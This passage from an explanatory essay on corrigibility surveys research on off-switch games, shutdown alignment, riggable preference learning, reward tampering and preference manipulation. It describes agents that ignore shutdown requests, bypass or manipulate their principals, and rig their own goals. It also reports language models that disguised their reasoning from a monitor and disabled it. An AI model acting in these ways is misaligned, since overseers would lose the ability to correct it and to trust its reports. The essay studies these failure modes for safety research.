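Planners that can't assign exact probabilities, and dislike that ambiguity, may also avoid information. Neth notes that exact updating on evidence is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. A sophisticated planner would therefore assign some probability to updating incorrectly. However small that probability is, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility means turning down free information. A switch that acts on Alice's answer automatically avoids these problems, but then misleading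 answers give Rob a reason not to ask.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far Alice has known everything relevant about the hotel. Garber and colleagues also assume a perfectly rational human who shares a payoff with the machine, and asking her doesn't reduce that payoff. But they give the human and the machine each some private information. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0, and otherwise it is as follows.

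| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the principal must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. This is the best joint policy, and under it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

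If the assistant could also tell her which type of code it had, she would make the right decision every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the machine can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. They prove the same for a human who already knows everything relevant that the machine knows, as in the original off-switch game. If the machine knows, or can be told, everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer.

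Garber and colleagues show that telling people more can make machines defer less. In another version of the game, the system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A yields 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems respectively, and type B yields −5, 3 and 3.

| | Always ask | Run type A, ask about type B |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only the first digit of the version | 1 | 5/6 |
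| She sees the full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

When the principal sees only the first digit, she refuses everything on 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant should then always ask, because running type A without asking would lose more on 1.1 than it gained on 1.0. When she sees the full number, she can allow code on 1.1 and refuse it only on 1.0. But if the assistant always asks, she also refuses type A code on 1.0, where it would have helped, because she can't tell it from the much more harmful type B. The assistant should therefore run type A without asking, which recovers that benefit and changes nothing else. Her better information has made it more valuable for the assistant to sort the cases before they reach her.

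Giving an assistant less information can also make it defer less. Suppose the principal has one of two systems, and a scanner separates routine code, which is very useful on either system, from two doubtful kinds, which help on one system and do damage on the other. The assistant runs the routine code and asks the principal about both doubtful kinds. If a poorer scanner confuses the milder doubtful kind with routine code, the mixture is still worth running on average on either system. The assistant then runs the whole mixture without asking, because it can't tell which cases in it are doubtful.

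A little communication doesn't reliably help either. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the machine send one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also find the same effects of information when the person ignores what the machine's decision to ask implies, so the reversals don't depend on the person drawing clever inferences.

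These are existence proofs, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They argue that bypassing someone may be wrong even when it gives her the highest payoff, because the payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about, perhaps including her wish to decide for herself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this game, and its planner would always ask because it scores waiting above any task. In the File Deletion Game, always asking would lower the user's payoff by three-quarters of a point on average if the planner could not report the type of code.

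### Conditions for shutting down properly

Carey and Everitt bring reliability and information together in one result about assistance agents, which, like Rob, maximise a person's utility while learning what it is. They call an agent shutdown-aligned if it shuts down whenever this would be better for her, judging by the information she has. An assistance agent is shutdown-aligned if four conditions hold:

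- By the time it decides whether to shut down, it has learned her values.
- Its decision settles the matter, so that no helper it has built keeps running afterwards.
- She never asks it to shut down when there is no need.
- Apart from her values, she has observed nothing that it hasn't.

A shutdown-aligned agent could decide for itself when to stop and ignore the principal's requests. Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. The agent must shut down whenever the principal asks. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral baseline. Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that people are afraid to switch it off.

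A shutdown-aligned agent will provably obey at least the requests that actually arise if it meets some further conditions. It must be cautious, it must not shut down in every case, and its decision must again settle the matter. It must also be unable to rule out that stopping is right whenever the principal asks it to stop or fails to be vigilant.

The two results are compatible only if the principal's requests to stop are reliable. One requires the agent to know her values, and the other requires it to take every request seriously. An agent can do both if she asks it to stop only when stopping is right. If she sometimes asks without need, an agent that knows her values and has seen everything she has seen can tell which requests are mistakes, and has a reason to ignore them.

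A nervous overseer can ask for shutdown more often than necessary and still be vigilant. This is safe under instructability, but it breaks the third condition for an assistance agent. The same conflict arises in the hotel example, where a confident Rob tolerates an Alice who approves too much and bypasses one who refuses too much.

Carey and Everitt also show that if the principal changes her mind, an agent that obeys her and ensures she is vigilant will still leave her no worse off than shutting it down would, whatever she comes to want, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. A shutdown-aligned agent doesn't guarantee this. If it has been ignoring her instructions because it already knew what she wanted, it may keep ignoring them even after she comes to want obedience.

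Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that lets the agent pursue its task only within constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. The constraints apply whether or not the agent finds the principal's requests persuasive. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the principal's true utility, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer with access to that could simply build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer reversible actions, and expect that some existing methods won't meet the theorems' requirements.

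### Whether to defer to someone who makes mistakes

A planner that overrules a mistaken Alice may be doing what she would want. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. They prove that if a robot's model for inferring preferences is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

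This robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. The worse the principal's judgement, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it takes longer to reach that gain because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants. A robot that always obeys can never do better than her own decisions.

Milli and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of human preferences is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. They find that this is easier with a robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain the principal's orders so far, without weighing them against a prior. Such a robot is at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that infers preferences. Its actions also stay the same even if it misjudges how noisy her orders are, a mistake that can make the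 theoretically optimal robot go wrong.

Neth accepts that overruling Alice can be rational, and that it looks acceptable from outside if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Rob will reason the same way from a strange prior. Suppose Rob believes that the room's value lies between −10 and 90, and Alice's answers are wrong 5% of the time. Rob books without asking. If its belief is right, booking is worth 40 points and waiting 38.45, so Alice gains 1.55 points. But if a better-informed observer would put the range at −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and waiting 16.7, so Alice loses 6.7 points because Rob didn't wait.

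A designer who thinks Rob's prior has more than about a 19% chance of being wrong in this way should therefore want Alice's answer to be binding, even though she is sometimes mistaken. If Rob had the same doubt, it would choose to wait without being forced.

Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that people mislead each other about their preferences too often for anyone to assume that planners will nearly always defer. This seems right for actions that nobody can undo. For a refundable hotel room, an occasional wrong booking may be acceptable if it means the principal has to answer far fewer questions. Rob can't be left to decide which of its own beliefs need this protection, because a planner with a strange prior doesn't doubt that prior.

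## When the planner can influence what the principal says

So far, Rob has had no part in Alice's mistakes. But an assistant that asks questions chooses when to ask, how to phrase the question and what to mention first, and these choices affect the answer. Whether Rob has a reason to exploit this depends on whether Alice's answer is evidence about something already settled, such as how much she would enjoy the room, or itself determines his goal.

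### Why a planner can't steer its own beliefs

Suppose Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the room. If Rob describes the hotel fairly, she says "yes" 95% of the time when she would like the room and 5% of the time when she wouldn't. If Rob mentions the rooftop pool and leaves out the price, these figures rise to 99% and 80%.

| | Chance of "yes" | Rob's belief after "yes" | Rob's belief after "no" | Average belief afterwards |
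|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair description | 59% | 97% | 7% | 60% |
| Pool but no price | 91% | 65% | 7% | 60% |

Leaving out the price gets Rob many more yeses, but Rob knows how it got them, so each one is weaker evidence that she would like the room. Rob's average belief that she would like it stays at 60% either way. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the short proof. The chance of a "yes" times Rob's belief after a "yes" is the probability that she says "yes" and would like the room. The same product for "no" is the probability that she says "no" and would like it. These cover every case in which she would like the room, so they add up to the probability Rob started with. The same rule, that a good reasoner can't expect its beliefs to move in a chosen direction, explained why the paperclip planner resists before it has finished learning.

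Rob also loses by slanting the description to leave out the price. In the −40 to 60 version of the example, asking fairly and obeying the answer is worth 16.7 points. Asking without the price is worth 11.4, because Alice then allows most of the bookings she would regret. If Rob's goal is instead to make bookings that Alice says "yes" to, at one point each, the fair description scores 0.59 and the slanted one 0.91, so he leaves out the price.

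This protection fails if Rob doesn't allow for its own influence on Alice's answers. If its software treats every "yes" as a response to a fair description, slanting the description raises its average belief from 60% to 89%. The noisily rational model of Alice has this fault because it makes her answers depend only on what the room is worth to her. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a model doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

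The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has described how a system could learn to mislead its own estimate of the principal's preferences. If designers train the part that chooses actions but leave the part that estimates preferences fixed, the first part could learn which phrasing gets a "yes" from the principal and use it to mislead the second. Shah argues that an optimal player of an assistance game can't do this, because it uses the same beliefs to choose actions and to estimate preferences, and because the reward, though unknown, is fixed.

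*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a reply to Shah, accepts this for facts the planner can't influence, but warns that many set-ups only appear to meet that condition. A planner might start with even odds on two goals and then adopt whichever one its programmer names. That resembles ordinary learning, but the planner can manipulate the programmer into naming a particular goal. The post adds that someone has to supply the rules for interpreting behaviour. For example, a man who keeps going back to a restaurant probably likes the food, but he may be going because he owes money to the mobster who runs it.

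An AI can gain by persuading its principal even when the principal's preferences are fixed. The post's example is a medical AI that knows an operation would help a patient but isn't allowed to operate without consent. If the patient's real preference is "operate only if I agree", the AI can learn this preference perfectly and still gain by persuading the patient to agree.

### Agents that would rather not ask

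Armstrong's 2015 paper shows how easily designers can build an agent that avoids learning what it ought to value. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 each to cake and death being the right thing to value. It can ask first, and it will believe the answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its current values.

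Suppose the agent judges what it would do after asking by those same half-and-half values. Half the time it would bake a cake worth 0.5, and half the time it would cause three deaths worth 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets by causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judges each action by the values it will have after asking, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

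Now suppose the agent predicts that the answer will be "cake". Asking would lead it to make one cake, worth 1. It can expect 1.5 if its values stay split between cake and death, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been very keen for somebody to confirm that cake was right.

As a remedy, Armstrong proposes a counterpart to the rule about beliefs, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action should change the agent's expected probability that a given set of values is correct, so an agent that knows it will be told "cake" must already value cake. This isn't quite enough, because the agent can still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it doesn't yet know which option is easy, and expects to hear that the right option is the hard one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the rule holds, but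 hearing the news would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the news. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact. He says it isn't clear how to build such an agent, or whether the requirement is too strong to be useful.

### The child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues later generalized these ideas. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions (the possible goals) based on everything the agent has done and observed. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover even the agent that puts its own note in the envelope.

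A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on the environment, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes the same idea as a process whose outcome depends only on an outside fact that the agent can't control.

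A process is **unriggable** if the agent's expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does, and **riggable** otherwise. The expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that Rob's average belief stayed at 60%.

Their example is a child who chooses between becoming a banker and a doctor by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

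| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child just learns which world it is in, but if they are certain to disagree, the child chooses its career by choosing a parent and has nothing left to learn.

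When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But its choice can still determine which career is right. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking is right if the child asks the mother and medicine is right if it asks the father, so no fixed fact about the world determines the right career.

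New information can also upset such a balance. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a case where the child finds one parent's diary. Suppose that after reading it the child thinks the father is 80% likely to say "doctor". The father is now 20% likely to say "banker" and the mother is still 50% likely to, so the child can rig the process towards "banker" by asking her. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both of them equally. The post concludes that an unriggable process which stays unriggable after new information must be uninfluenceable.

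### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. The agent gets a point if its side wins, but before the toss it can change the goal so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games by trying, reversing the goal raises its expected score from 0.5 to nearly 1.

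The swap violates Armstrong's stricter condition from 2015 because, if the coin lands heads, it changes the chance that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goal after every history. In the chess example, this counterpart doesn't fix the agent's behaviour. Suppose a hidden fact settles in advance which colour the agent wants to win, and the swap changes which colour it plays. The agent can no longer control the goal, but its best policy is the same as before, so it still throws the game. The definition of an uninfluenceable process requires the goal to track some fact, but not necessarily the one the designers had in mind.

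*Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain account of the same work, makes a similar point with two guards, one honest and one a liar. An AI that picks a guard at random and believes the answer is learning properly by these definitions, even though it will often learn the wrong thing. An AI that first works out which guard is honest, and commits to an answer only when it is sure, seems more sensible, but its learning process is riggable. If it expects an inconvenient answer from the honest guard, it can stop investigating just before it is sure, or force the guard to say something else.

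### What rigging can cost

Rigging can be wasteful as well as dishonest. Suppose the child's mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point. If banking is the right career, asking the mother gives 9 points and asking the father gives 10. If medicine is right, asking her gives 0 and asking him gives 1. Asking her is worse under both goals, but the child still does it, because it compares the 9 points from asking her and wanting to be a banker with the 1 point from asking him and wanting to be a doctor.

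Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy is guaranteed to do better under every goal that the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals would lead the best policy to do it. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others while keeping the structure of the learning process, including its weighted averages. A riggable agent therefore won't necessarily waste reward under its actual goals, but a designer who keeps a riggable process is relying on those particular goals to prevent it.

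### The gridworld results

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies just north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and the agent loses 0.1 every turn. An agent that asks neither parent stays split between the two goals.

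They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. Both learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each set-up was run 1,000 times. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, so the true scores below measure success by her answer.

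| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
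| Both the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent's reported reward is more than five times the counterfactual agent's. A developer who compared the two by reported reward would choose the standard agent, which does not ask.

The 2.45 result reflects a different kind of failure. The agent asks the father because he is closer, and it doesn't influence his answer. It does badly only because the researchers made the mother the authority, and the same behaviour would have been right if they had chosen the father. The experiment is also very small, and its results follow from the arithmetic, so it shows that an ordinary learning method finds these policies, but not how often larger systems would.

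An overseer might not consider the 9.5 the mildest failure, even though it looks like only a wasted trip to ask a question whose answer the agent already knows. The standard agent doesn't count banking as its goal until the mother has said so, whereas the counterfactual agent acts on a prediction and never speaks to her. If the prediction were wrong, she would find out only afterwards. Learning a fixed fact removes the reason to tamper with her answer, but it brings back the problem of fully updated deference.

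### Asking what she would have said

The counterfactual agent follows the third envelope instruction, which was to pursue the goal that somebody would have put in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues turn this idea into a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they take the histories that this policy would have produced and the goals that the original process would have learned from them. The agent's goal in that environment is the average of those goals, weighted by the probability of each history. The agent can then behave quite differently from the default policy without changing its goal.

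In the hotel example, the default policy might be to send Alice a fair description at nine in the morning. Rob's target is then whatever she would have said in reply. Rob could still leave out the price, but her "yes" would then be weak evidence of what she would have said to the fair description. The easiest way to find that out is to send the fair description.

Someone has to choose the default, and that choice can decide the outcome, as it did when the researchers sent the default agent to the mother. The default here can't be that nobody turned Rob on, because then nobody would have asked Alice about the hotel. Rob must also predict what would have happened under the default, which never occurred. Everitt and colleagues think an agent could learn to do this if the same stable mechanisms produce Alice's answers in both the actual and the default situations. Designers would then not have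 to specify how her answers relate to her preferences, which they must do for an agent that learns those preferences directly.

The repair can weaken correction. Suppose Rob discovers that builders are about to start work next door to the hotel and tells Alice, who says "no". Under the default policy she would never have heard about the builders and would have said "yes", so Rob's target is still "yes". Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the default policy. They also warn that such agents still have an incentive to gather information and might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

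### Correction while the system is running

Near the end of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues admit that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process unriggable, designers therefore have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This admission matters more than the gridworld for anyone who wants a correctable planner.

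Suppose Alice can replace Rob's learning rule whenever she dislikes how Rob is turning out. She does so 30% of the time if Rob shows her its plans clearly, and 5% of the time if it keeps them vague. The goal Rob ends up with then depends on how Rob behaves, so the process is riggable. Alice could avoid this only by making her changes without regard to Rob's behavior, but then she would hardly be overseeing it.

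If Rob treats her change as evidence about some fixed fact, it gains nothing by keeping its plans vague, but it could also dismiss the change as a mistake, as Carey's faulty planner dismissed the order to shut down. If her change is binding whatever Rob thinks of it, she can correct Rob, but Rob has a reason to manage what she sees. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes another proposal, in which designers learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and reward the agent according to the frozen copy. Nothing the person says later can alter the agent's reward, which removes a reason to manipulate her but also prevents her from correcting an error in the copy.

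A process can become riggable without anyone meaning to change it. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret part of an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. The bot can't affect whether a user knows the password while it can send only one fixed message, but once it can send any message, it can tell users the password and earn the reward for admitting them.

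The reinforcement-learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a goal of this kind for future systems. In their plan, which *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses, a neural network turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Users report how satisfied they are as the agent learns, and their reports adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton include this feedback so that people can identify and correct misalignment. But the agent's actions affect those reports, as they do when developers train language models on users' ratings, so the process is riggable in the sense defined here.

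### Making influence worthless

A planner has a reason to steer a riggable learning process only if it scores its actions by the goal it will end up with. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it does. In several other designs, the planner doesn't score its actions this way, so its behaviour still affects its later goal but it gains nothing from the effect.

Armstrong's 2015 paper contains an early version, which extends his utility indifference from shutdown to changes of goal. When the agent switches from goal u to goal v, it receives the score it would have expected from keeping u, minus the score it now expects from v. It therefore pursues u wholeheartedly until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. However, before the switch it doesn't care about its later goals at all, so it would give up anything it was going to value tomorrow for a tiny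 gain today. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) groups this method with other ways of modifying rewards so that agents don't manipulate the probability of a chosen event.

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward settings mistakenly favour rocks. The settings become correct if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change them by stepping on certain squares.

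| How the agent scores its plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By whatever the settings are at each moment | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| By the present settings, allowing for how a change would alter its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present settings, as though its later behaviour would never change | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
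| By the user's true wishes, treating her correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that plans as though its later behaviour will never change accepts corrections, but it can't prepare for them and has no reason to protect its settings from accidents. An agent that treats corrections as evidence does prepare for them, but may ignore one it misreads. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two. The agent learns about a fixed fact and plans as though nobody will ever alter the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a rule that always returns the present settings, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

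This is the most direct answer to the admission by Armstrong and colleagues, since it doesn't rely on the learning process for both kinds of protection. Learning a fixed fact protects Alice's answers from steering, and ignoring future changes to the learning process keeps that process open to repair. The approach requires, among other things, that the agent's goal affect the world only through its actions. Otherwise, the agent might want to change its goal, for example because other people would cooperate more with it if it had a different one.

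Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, revised in August 2026, separates the two jobs in a similar way. The transformed planner scores each action as if it were going to refuse all updates, so it can't gain by talking Alice out of sending one or by talking her into an easier goal. But if Rob's original goal is to collect yeses, the transformed Rob still leaves out the price, because leaving it out scores 0.91 and including it scores 0.59, whether or not anyone updates Rob. The transformation therefore protects Alice's corrections from steering, but it protects her ordinary answers only if the original goal already did.

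Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal, they tried to disguise their reasoning about 16% of the time. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, these rates fell to 0.1% and 1%, respectively. The models cheated on about nine tasks in ten with either goal, as the theory predicts, because the transformation doesn't fix a bad task. Current models can therefore act on such a goal when a prompt describes it, but Hudson has not yet tested whether training would instil it.

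Because these designs make the planner indifferent to corrections, it gains nothing by hiding facts that would prompt Alice to make one, but it also gains nothing by pointing them out. If a short report saves time, Rob will write one, and Alice may miss a problem just as she would have if Rob had hidden it. Designers would have to make informing her part of the original goal, and define it by what she needs to know rather than by whether she says she is satisfied. They would also need to consider whether Rob can change what she wants as well as what she says. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls her reward uninfluenceable only if it would develop the same way whatever the AI did.

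## When the planner can change what the principal wants or sees

Suppose each time Alice travels, Rob proposes a hotel 10% more expensive than the last. Each stay raises what she expects of a hotel, so she approves every booking and enjoys every room. After ten increases, the price of a night has risen from 100 euros to about 260. Rob asked her each time, described each hotel fairly and would have accepted a "no". But at the time of her first trip Alice would have refused the last hotel, and she would now find the first one shabby.

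Alice's veto protects her from whatever is bad by her own standards, but it doesn't stop Rob from changing those standards. Preventing him from steering her answers doesn't help either, because her answers are accurate.

### Preferences that actions can change

Micah Carroll and colleagues model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of planning, actions change the state of the world, and a single reward function scores each change. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores an action, including her wants, beliefs and moods. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and her cognitive state from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

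The same action can now have several scores, one for each state of mind in which the principal might judge it. If one plan is best by all of these scores, the planner can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which scores count, because the model doesn't specify this.

Carroll and colleagues say that a planner influences someone if her state of mind develops differently than it would have if the planner had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every plan that best achieves it influences her. The definition includes side effects, so a planner can influence her without trying to change her preferences.

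The model also assumes that the planner knows every reward function and how each action would change the principal. The planner therefore has no uncertainty about what she wants, and the argument for deference in the off-switch game depended on that uncertainty.

### Bob and the conspiracy material

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy material. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows it to him, and returns to his ordinary views if the system leaves him alone.

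| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the material |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's ordinary standards | 10 | −100 |
| Score by his standards as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the planner adds up the scores over H steps and judges each step by the standards Bob has at the time. Leaving him alone scores 10H. Showing him the material at every step loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0 over two steps, but showing him the material wins by 100 to 30 over three, and its lead grows with each further step. The planner therefore converts Bob whenever its plan covers more than two steps, and he ends up sincerely satisfied.

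If the planner had to ask first, Bob would refuse, and the plan would fail at its first step. Requiring consent at every step therefore helps when the change begins with something the person hates. It doesn't help Alice, who likes each new hotel when Rob proposes it.

If Bob objects strongly enough to conversion, he could prevent it in a ten-step plan by scoring the first showing below −800. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end. They also note that summing the scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same for both versions of Bob, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

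### Serving only the preferences he started with

The obvious fix is to score every step by Bob's original standards. Showing him the material then loses 100 each time, however much he comes to like it, so the planner doesn't show it to him.

This works because Bob started with views that most readers would want to protect. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same planner would show him the material at every step. If he then happened to recover his ordinary views, it would convert him back, because it still scores his life by his original standards. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

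Measuring Bob's preferences again from time to time may not fix this. If the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same each time.

Serving someone's initial wishes can also change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but never starts. His assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and each further step scores −10 by his new standards. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the plan is going well by his original standards. The change in his preferences is a side effect of the life he originally wanted, and the assistant gets no credit for causing it.

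### Eight ways to score a life that changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each does with Bob, starting from his ordinary views unless it says otherwise.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | What happens to Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by his standards at that step | The planner converts him if the plan has more than two steps | It rewards making people easier to please |
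| Final reward | Every step by the standards he ends with | The planner converts him even in a one-step plan | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by the standards he starts with | The planner leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step by the standards he would have had without the planner | The planner leaves him alone | It gives no credit for helping him improve on those standards, and still makes Derek a poet |
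| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but only for plans that leave the course of his standards unchanged | The planner leaves him alone | It forbids welcome changes too, and often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, by his present standards | The planner leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | It misses later harm and makes the planner less capable |
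| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of standards that designers consider correct | It depends on the set they choose | Someone has to choose, and serving those standards may still move him away from them |
| ParetoUD | Inaction must not beat the plan by any standards he could come to have | The planner leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

A planner maximizing final reward can control the state from which people look back. This weakens the case for the objective, which is that people often judge things better in hindsight. The highest-scoring plan keeps Derek writing poetry until just before the end and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns in time for the final assessment, and he approves of the years he spent writing poetry.

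ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, takes the opposite approach and gives every possible version of the person a veto. A plan π qualifies if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected score under R_θ is at least that of doing nothing. The planner then picks a qualifying plan that no other qualifying plan can beat for one version of the person without doing worse for another. This protects Bob, since his ordinary standards rule out any plan that includes conspiracy material. But the more the possible versions of a person disagree, the fewer plans qualify.

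Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be very useful. The examples are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere. The examples don't show how often an objective would fail in practice. Natural-shifts reward, which is related to the counterfactual targets that Armstrong and colleagues studied, might work well where people's views usually develop sensibly on their own.

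### How far ahead the planner looks

Under real-time reward, the planner didn't influence Bob when the plan had only two steps, so a designer might hope to prevent influence by keeping plans short. This helps in two ways. The planner can't carry out a campaign that takes more steps than the plan allows, and it has less time to make up for any score it loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases where the change is permanent. They prove that if the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a long enough plan under real-time reward always includes the change.

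But a planner with a short horizon also ignores later harm. If it looks only one step ahead, it posts clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the reader's trust afterwards. A planner with a longer horizon accounts for that loss and avoids clickbait, at least until its last step. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Both effects can occur in the same case. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person uninfluenced yields 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on.

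| Steps in the plan | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

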